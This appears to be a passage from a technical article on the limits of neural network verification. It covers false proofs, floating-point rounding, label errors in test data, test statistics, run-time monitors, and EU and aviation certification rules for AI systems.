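Eight of the 13 tools produced at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect, a category that includes missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Of the 1,135 incorrect results, 955 came from Agate, an unfinished tool with a bug in its counterexample output. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and the winner had one. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one.

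More false proofs may have gone unnoticed. For most problems the right answer is unknown, so the organisers can reject a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. The set's designers had removed almost every problem with a known counterexample, so the set is poorly suited to exposing false proofs. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other sets.

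Two sets are better for checking the verifiers themselves. One contains networks built from logic puzzles with known answers, much like the 3-SAT example. The other contains counterexamples hidden where an ordinary search is unlikely to find them, and the winner's one incorrect result came from this set.

Some results recorded as proofs come from unsound methods. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs and reports a property as true if its search finds no violation, a method its developer describes as unsound.

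A verifier can support its result with a proof certificate, a record of the argument that a separate, much simpler program can check. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the user then has to trust only the checker. The verifier Marabou can already produce certificates, and researchers have written a checker that uses exact arithmetic, although it is slower. The competition's organisers hope to require certificates eventually.

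### Attempts to reach language models

DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments on emergent misalignment, has 671 billion parameters. That is almost 5,000 times as many as VGG-16 and nearly nine million times as many as the larger of the competition's two vision transformers.

Memory is one obstacle, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the calculation between two graphics processors. Their first method nearly halved the peak memory on each processor but made the bounds much looser in deep networks. Their second left the bounds identical to the last bit and saved 34 to 39% of peak memory on wide networks. But during branch and bound, the adjustable slopes took up more memory than the network's weights, so dividing the weights solves only part of the memory problem. Extra processors also do not change the growth in the number of cases.

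*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies bounds to GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to test whether the predicted next token stays the same when the input embeddings change slightly. For changes of size 0.002, it certified 40% of 50 examples. But the method multiplies its error allowance by a safety factor chosen by experiment. A factor of 1.5 certified 54% but produced some false certificates. A factor of 2 produced none in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model, which is good evidence that the larger factor works, but not a proof. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) instead looks for more precise bounds for transformers.

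Stating what to prove would remain a problem even with larger computers. A region of embeddings contains many points that correspond to no text. Cordeiro and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a network represents "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. A verifier that allows every value from 0 to 1 may find a counterexample at 0.97, a value that means neither. Listing only the meaningful values avoids this, but each additional alternative greatly increases the computation that verification requires.

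For the competition's sentence classifiers, a separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier then checks a small classifier on the smallest box that contains the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence. The proof covers every point in that box, but the language model may place another rewording outside it. For a requirement such as "never give harmful medical advice", nobody has a formula that separates the allowed outputs from the forbidden ones.

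### Proofs of wrong answers

A robustness proof needs a reference answer that the network's output must match. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use the network's own answer at the central input. Vorobyov and Ilyushin use the correct class, in practice the dataset label. Neither the network's answer nor the label is guaranteed to be true.

The step function from the first section, ReLU(10x − 5) − ReLU(10x − 6), equals 1 for every x from 0.6 upwards. Suppose the right answer is 1 only above 0.8, but annotators wrongly labelled everything above 0.55 as 1. A verifier can easily prove that the output is 1 for every x between 0.65 and 0.75. The proof is correct, but the network's answer is wrong for every input in that range.

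The next table shows what happens when the network's answer is the same throughout the region that the verifier checks.

| Network's answer | Label | Reference: network's answer | Reference: label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Proof of a right answer | Proof of a right answer |
| Right | Wrong | Proof of a right answer | No proof, although the network is right |
| Wrong | Right | Proof of a wrong answer | No proof |
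| Wrong, same as label | Wrong | Proof of a wrong answer | Proof of a wrong answer |

The last row is typical of systematic errors. All 45 of Larson and Leach's document classifiers classified the placeholder pages as advertisements, and most of those pages were labelled that way. If that classification is stable under small changes, a verifier would certify it with either reference.

Random errors are more likely than systematic ones to interfere with a proof. If the region of wrong answers around a memorised wrong label overlaps the neighbourhood of a correctly classified image, the verifier finds a counterexample there. A network that has learned a systematic error can give the same wrong answer across a wide region, and it may be easiest to certify there.

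Wrong labels also distort the share of test images with a proof. If 12% of a test set's labels are wrong, as Volkov and colleagues estimate for ImageNet's validation images, a network that always gave the true answer could score at most 88% against those labels.

A property that does not depend on the data can expose such errors. The engineers who designed the collision avoidance software behind ACAS Xu wrote its properties themselves. Cordeiro and colleagues describe one under which the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. If the network had learned to give that advice from faulty data, a verifier could find the violation. The 47 counterexamples in the competition show that trained networks do break such rules. The properties cover only situations that the engineers thought to include, and they can contain mistakes too.

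Local robustness proofs also cover only the neighbourhoods that someone chose to check. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) constructs problems in which a network is robust on all the training and validation data but unstable on some future inputs. In the mildest version with 20 input dimensions, about one future input in 2.1 million is unstable, so there is a 99.5% chance that all of 10,000 data points are stable. Unstable inputs become even rarer as dimensions are added. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for new inputs but allows a very low failure rate.

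The same paper gives a reason to verify networks even when their measured error is zero. In other problems it constructs, a network classifies all the data correctly, yet tiny changes to the inputs can reverse its answer on nearly half of the data points. With 10,000 data points, the probability that at least 4,800 are unstable is above 99.9%. Another network with the same architecture is also correct on all the data and is stable. Checking the neighbourhood of each data point can distinguish the two networks, which the usual loss cannot do. Their weights can be arbitrarily close, so in these problems a proof for one network might no longer hold after even a tiny change to its weights.

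### The network on paper and the network that runs

Most verifiers analyse a network with exact real numbers, but computers run it with rounded ones. Double-precision numbers have 53 significant binary digits, so beyond 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion) they can represent only every second whole number. With the usual rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 becomes 2⁵³. The order of the operations therefore matters, as it did on the language model servers in the first section:

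- (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0
- (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

Some verifiers account for their own rounding errors by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. This guarantees that the limits contain the exact mathematical result, but not that they contain the deployed program's output, because rounding can make that output depend on the order in which the program adds numbers. For example, a verifier may add a set of numbers in one order and get exactly 1, while the program adds the same numbers in another order and outputs 0.

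Szász and colleagues proved that this problem occurs with any fixed rounding rule in the standard floating-point formats. If the deployed program may add numbers in any order, interval bounds miss a possible output for some sums and orders of calculation. They extended the result to the linear bounds of tools such as CROWN. Output bounds would be safe if the verifier calculated the lower bound in the order that gives the lowest result and the upper bound in the order that gives the highest. Sorting the numbers by size does not always give the lowest result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding these orders is NP-hard. They also showed that someone can design a network to pass verification and behave differently once deployed.

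Ordinary networks rarely add numbers as different in size as 2⁵³ and 1, so rounding usually matters most where two answers have almost equal scores. A proof with a wide enough margin still holds for the running network. For example, if the proof shows that the right class always leads by at least 0.01, and a separate analysis shows that rounding can change the lead by at most 0.001, the answer can't change. Without such a margin, the proof may not hold for the running network. Jia and Rinard, cited by Cordeiro and colleagues, found inputs for which the running network violated a property that a verifier had proved using real-number arithmetic.

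Rounding is one part of what Cordeiro and colleagues call the "implementation gap". Verifiers usually read a network from a file in a standard format, ONNX, and developers may make mistakes when they convert the original network. The file does not record the order of additions. The software that runs the network may also merge layers to save time or choose a different calculation method for each workload. Programs that verify ordinary software could in principle check all this code, but its size and complexity make this difficult.

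The competition's organisers changed their rules in 2026 because of the rounding problem. In earlier years, a counterexample could slightly violate a problem's limits, so one tool could prove a property while another found an accepted counterexample to it. Under the new rules, the input must meet its conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output clearly violates the property, the counterexample counts in full and any claimed proof is wrong. If the output violates the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still earns full points, but other tools are not penalised for claiming a proof.

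Contradictory answers can therefore both earn points. One set in the secondary track had 50 problems about an adaptive cruise control system. The winner received credit for 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, covering all 50 problems. Two other tools each received credit for 17 counterexamples, so at least one property was counted as both proved and violated.

One remedy is to fix the order of execution. Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds contain the running network's output if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding as the deployed program. The Thinking Machines experiment with 1,000 identical answers showed that the order can be fixed even for language models. But the proof holds only for that set-up, so the developer has to repeat it after any change to the software or hardware that affects the arithmetic.

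Another remedy is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a small unit. If the unit is 0.01, then 0.37 + 0.05 − 0.37 becomes 37 + 5 − 37, which gives 5 in any order as long as no intermediate result is too large to store. Multiplication may still require rounding, but the rounding error has a known limit. Converting a network to this form, often with 8-bit whole numbers, changes its weights, so the proof must cover the converted network.

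Cordeiro and colleagues add that such networks need different verification methods from those designed for real numbers. Using coarser numbers does not necessarily make proofs easier to find. Most of the weights in the competition's traffic sign networks can only be 1 or −1, yet none of the 13 tools proved any property of them.

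## Testing and certifying networks whose data contain errors

When no verifier can prove a property of a network, developers have to rely on tests. A test supports a claim about the network's failure rate only if it resembles real use and its recorded answer is correct. Even then, the number of tests limits how low a failure rate developers can claim.

### What a perfect test record shows

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives in use, and a developer tests it on n inputs drawn independently from the same source. The network passes every test with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 3/n, that probability is about 5%. A developer who sees no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

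After 3,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.1%. If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the limit rises to about 0.16%.

Aviation requires far lower failure rates. European and US guidance for large aeroplanes sets a maximum rate for each severity of failure. The table shows how many failure-free flight hours would demonstrate each rate with 95% confidence, and how long 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take to complete them.

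| Severity of failure | Maximum rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | about 5 weeks |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about ordinary flight software in 1993, so the problem is not specific to neural networks. Aviation authorities instead accept ordinary software because its developers write down what it has to do, trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and check every step.

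The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests are independent. If 3,000 video frames come from only 30 flights, and a network that fails on one frame tends to fail on others from the same flight, the developer has closer to 30 independent tests, and the limit is about 10%.

Reusing the tests weakens the result too. Suppose a developer tries up to 20 versions of a network, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and stops when one passes all 3,000 tests. Each version has only about a 5% chance of passing, but if the versions fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. A retrained network also needs new tests.

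The hardest assumption to check is that the tests resemble real use. If 1% of the inputs in use show fog and none of the tests do, 3,000 tests without a failure show only that failures are rare in clear weather. The network might fail on every foggy input, so the overall failure rate could be as high as about 1.1%. More tests in clear weather would hardly lower that figure.

### Wrong answers in the test set

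Test sets contain wrong labels for the same reasons as training sets. Suppose a random 3% of the labels in a two-class test are wrong, and a model gives the true answer 99% of the time. It matches the recorded label when both are right or both are wrong, so its score is

0.99 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.03 = 96.1%.

A developer who knows the share η of wrong labels can correct a test score for them by calculating the true accuracy as (score − η)/(1 − 2η). With η = 3%, a score of 96.1% corresponds to an accuracy of about 99%. If η were really 2%, the same score would mean an accuracy of about 98%, or twice as many errors. For a very accurate model, a small uncertainty about the labels can matter more than the model's own mistakes.

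No such formula works for systematic errors, because a model may have learned them. For example, the 3% of labels that are wrong might all follow one rule that the training labels also follow.

| Model | True accuracy | Score on the faulty test |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the true answer for 99% of inputs of every kind | 99.0% | 96.1% |
| Repeats the labellers' mistakes and is right on 99% of the rest | 96.0% | 99.0% |

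A developer who picks the higher-scoring model gets the one with four times as many errors. This can easily happen because the same annotators usually label both the training and test data.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. The figures ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits in MNIST to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. They found about 6% for ImageNet's validation images, half the 12% that Volkov and colleagues estimated in 2026. The 6% figure is a lower limit, because people reviewed only labels that a program had flagged. The two teams may also have judged ambiguous images differently.

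Test answers supplied by experts can also be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems and solutions, and the researchers added specific values so that a program could check numerical answers. At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have made errors in several problems, but when the researchers consulted the specialists, they found subtle mistakes in the original solutions. In each of these cases, the model's answer agreed with the corrected solution.

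After the corrections, the model had solved 49 of the 50 problems. The researchers also found that two questions did not fully specify the conventions to use, so they now accept more than one answer to each. Even with a perfect answer key, one failure in 50 independent problems is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 9% on similar problems.

Checking only the answers that a program marks as wrong can make a score too high, because nobody rechecks a wrong answer that matches a wrong solution. This is unlikely to matter much in the physics test, since two independent mistakes rarely lead to the same long number. It matters a great deal in the two-class example with systematic errors, where a reviewer who looked only at disagreements would miss all of the 3% of wrong labels that the second model had learned to repeat, and the model's corrected score would still be 99%.

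### Finding the wrong labels

Rechecking every label can take years, as it did for Larson and Leach, so developers use programs to choose which labels people should check first.

One widely used method, confident learning, works as follows:

1. Divide the data into parts. For each part, train a model on the other parts and use it to predict the labels, so that the model cannot simply repeat a label it has memorised.
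2. For each class, take the examples that carry its label and average the probability the model gives to that class. This average is the class's threshold.
3. If an example's probability for a different class reaches that class's threshold, flag its label as a likely error.

Suppose pages labelled "memo" get an average memo probability of 0.8. A page labelled "letter" with a memo probability of 0.85 is then a likely error, but one with 0.7 is not. Each class has its own average as a threshold because a model may be much more confident about some classes than others. A table of the flagged labels shows which classes annotators confuse and can reveal a systematic error that the model has not learned.

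Northcutt and colleagues used this method to search their ten test sets and then asked crowd workers to check the flagged labels. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. A developer who deleted every flagged example automatically would therefore lose many correct ones, probably including unusual cases that the network most needs to learn.

A shorter list can be more precise. About 94 of the top 100 items on Bathula and Joshi's list were real mistakes, but that figure does not measure how many errors were further down the list.

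A developer can estimate how many errors a program misses by checking a random sample of the labels it did not flag. Suppose the program flags 5% of a dataset, and half of the flagged labels are wrong. If 1% of a large sample of the other labels are also wrong, then about 3.45% of the dataset is mislabelled, and the program has found about 72% of the errors.

Another way to find errors, called model disagreement, is to train several different models and look for examples where they agree with each other but not with the label. This works well for random errors, which different models have no common reason to predict. It fails when all the models have learned the same mistake. With Larson and Leach's 45 classifiers, for example, this method would miss the 43 placeholder pages labelled "advertisement" and flag the 11 labelled differently. Confident learning would probably do the same, because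 it too relies on a model trained on the faulty labels.

Having several people relabel the data helps if their mistakes are independent. If each person is wrong 10% of the time on a two-class task, the majority vote of three people is wrong 2.8% of the time. But people who follow the same unclear instructions, or look at the same blurred image, tend to make the same mistakes. In the version of CIFAR-10 that Paleka and Sanyal used, about 9% of the labels were wrong, although each was the majority choice of three people.

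Most of these methods also start from existing labels, so they cannot find objects that nobody marked or kinds of example that nobody collected. Training-data attribution can help trace a wrong output to its source, but only after someone has noticed that the output is wrong.

### Monitoring a network in use

A run-time monitor is a separate program that checks a network while it operates and triggers a safe response if something looks wrong. The response might be to ignore the network's output, alert a person or switch to a simpler controller. Monitors can check different things:

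- whether the input lies within the conditions for which the developer tested the network, such as a range of altitudes
- whether the input or the network's internal values are unlike those seen in training
- whether the output is physically possible and agrees with other sensors
- whether the mix of inputs or the rate of errors is drifting over months of use.

The first two checks address untested conditions. If a monitor rejected 99% of the foggy images in the earlier example, the foggy images the network still acted on would make up only 0.01% of all inputs, and the possible overall failure rate would drop from about 1.1% to about 0.11%.

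A monitor also raises false alarms, and these can outnumber the real ones if problems are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is outside the tested conditions, and the monitor detects 99% of these but also rejects 1% of normal inputs. Only about one alarm in 100 is then real. People who receive the alarms may soon ignore them, and a system that switches to its backup on every alarm will do so for about one input in 100.

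Checks for unusual inputs offer little protection against systematic errors in the training data. If the training data contain hundreds of placeholder pages, another one is not unusual, and the network may assign high confidence to its wrong answer. A monitor trained on the same data can make the same error. A monitor that uses other information is more likely to catch it, for example by checking a camera's height estimate against a radar measurement.

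There also has to be a safe response when the monitor detects a problem. A delivery robot can usually stop, but an aircraft on final approach cannot, so its monitor has to raise the alarm early enough for the pilot or another system to take over.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for certain sensitive purposes, such as biometric identification, and systems that serve as safety components in products.

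The European Commission's text of *Article 10* requires developers to train, validate and test a system on relevant data that represent its intended use well enough. For that use, the data must also be complete and contain no errors "to the best extent possible". The Commission's summary of the article, which is not legally binding, omits "to the best extent possible" and calls for data that are free of errors. Hardly any large dataset could meet that stricter wording.

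The article requires developers to use suitable practices for labelling and cleaning data, and for finding gaps in them. Developers must also look for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The article sets no maximum error rate, but these duties address systematic errors more directly than a count of wrong labels would.

The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires the finished system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that occur in the system or its surroundings. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples. If a system continues to learn in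 use, they must reduce the risk that its biased outputs become its future inputs.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical thresholds for accuracy or robustness. Instead, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring them. A declared accuracy of 99% therefore means little without information about the test labels and how closely the test resembled real use.

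These requirements do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product.

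The reasons the text gives are delays in preparing standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities. It also lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the requirements address. EU lawmakers adopted the changes on 8 July 2026, and they took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Systems on the market before the new dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Further units of the same type and model can also be sold without meeting the new requirements if the design stays the same. Some networks trained on poorly checked data could therefore remain on sale after 2028.

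### Learning assurance in aviation

The AI Act applies to aviation indirectly. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed aviation rules for AI safety components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working on such rules for several years.

The usual method of tracing requirements to code does not work for a neural network, because no single weight implements a requirement such as "recognise the runway" and much of the requirement exists only in the choice of examples. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of existing aviation standards to this shift from written requirements to data.

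EASA's approach is learning assurance, a set of planned activities meant to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on new and slightly altered inputs. In a 2024 concept paper, EASA lists among the main challenges ensuring that data are correct and representative and that the network has no unintended behaviour. EASA describes the paper as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance, but companies can use it to prepare for certification. Its examples include a camera system that guides landings and a system for automatic taxiing.

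In a September 2026 paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) expects a developer to declare an operational domain, the conditions in which the system may work, and to show that the system is safe and reliable within it. The evidence covers how the developer selected and labelled the data, how well the data represent the domain, and how the network performs in normal, abnormal and extreme conditions. After the system enters service, the operator must watch for declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour.

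The amount of evidence required depends on the risk. EASA suggests that a software tool may need no separate approval if someone independently verifies all its outputs, but should need approval if people rely on its outputs for safety without such a check. EASA also warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, because people can trust a system too much or too little.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first formal proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. EASA wrote it in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second formal proposal would follow in 2026, but EASA's September 2026 list of its recent work did not include one.

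In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, a non-binding guidance document, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to advanced automation that may operate with no person present.

EASA also funded MLEAP, a two-year research project on practical ways to check whether a dataset is complete and representative. The project's report includes a grid to help developers choose a method and separately covers rare "corner cases", which a random sample may easily miss.

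### Unfinished industry standards

Regulators set objectives, but engineers also need an agreed way to meet them. In aviation, a joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, has worked on one since 2019. Its planned standard, numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983, covers the development and certification of aircraft and ground systems that use machine learning.

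The standard has taken longer than planned. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, and a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) that month gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still listed the standard as under development. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

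For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It covers dangerous behaviour that can result when an AI component performs inadequately, contains a design error or runs on faulty hardware. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a provisional document that the organisation must turn into a full standard or withdraw within six years.

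### The case for certification and the case against

The case for certification is that a system can be safe even if its network sometimes fails. Developers can collect and check data much more thoroughly when the operational domain is narrow. A network that recognises runways at 20 listed airports in daylight must handle far fewer kinds of input than one that must recognise runways anywhere.

An independent safeguard can deal with most of the remaining failures. If a network fails once in 100,000 hours and a monitor misses one failure in 10,000, the two fail together once in a billion hours. Engineers could support both figures with a realistic number of tests. The network would have to run for 300,000 hours without failing, and the monitor would have to detect all of 30,000 network failures, produced in simulation, for example.

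The calculation holds only if the monitor's misses are unrelated to the cause of the network's failures. If 1% of the network's failures come from a flaw that the monitor shares, such as the same labelling mistake, the two fail together at least once in 10 million hours, 100 times the allowed rate. The simulated failures would also have to resemble the real ones, including those nobody has thought of.

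The case against certifying neural networks for the most critical uses starts from a weakness of data checks. They can find errors that somebody can recognise, but checking existing entries cannot reveal a hazard that is missing from the data and that nobody has considered. Descriptions of an operational domain have a similar gap. Engineers use terms such as daylight and visibility, but two images that fit the same description can differ in many ways, and a network may react strongly to a difference that the description does not mention.

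Testing cannot show that ordinary flight software meets the one-in-a-billion requirement either. But its developers can explain why each part of the code is there, and the industry has decades of experience with their methods. Learning assurance has no comparable record, and its main aviation standard is still a draft. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on work from 2021 to 2024, finds great potential in uses such as collision avoidance but also uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence. Formal proofs can help with small networks and precisely stated rules, but not with a requirement as broad as recognising every runway.

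The evidence for certifying a network is strongest when its failure would have limited consequences or an independent system could catch the failure in time. A few weeks of flying by a large fleet can provide meaningful statistics on major failures, but not on catastrophic ones. Neither tests nor current methods of checking data come close to demonstrating the required safety for a network whose mistake could destroy an aircraft before anything else could intervene.
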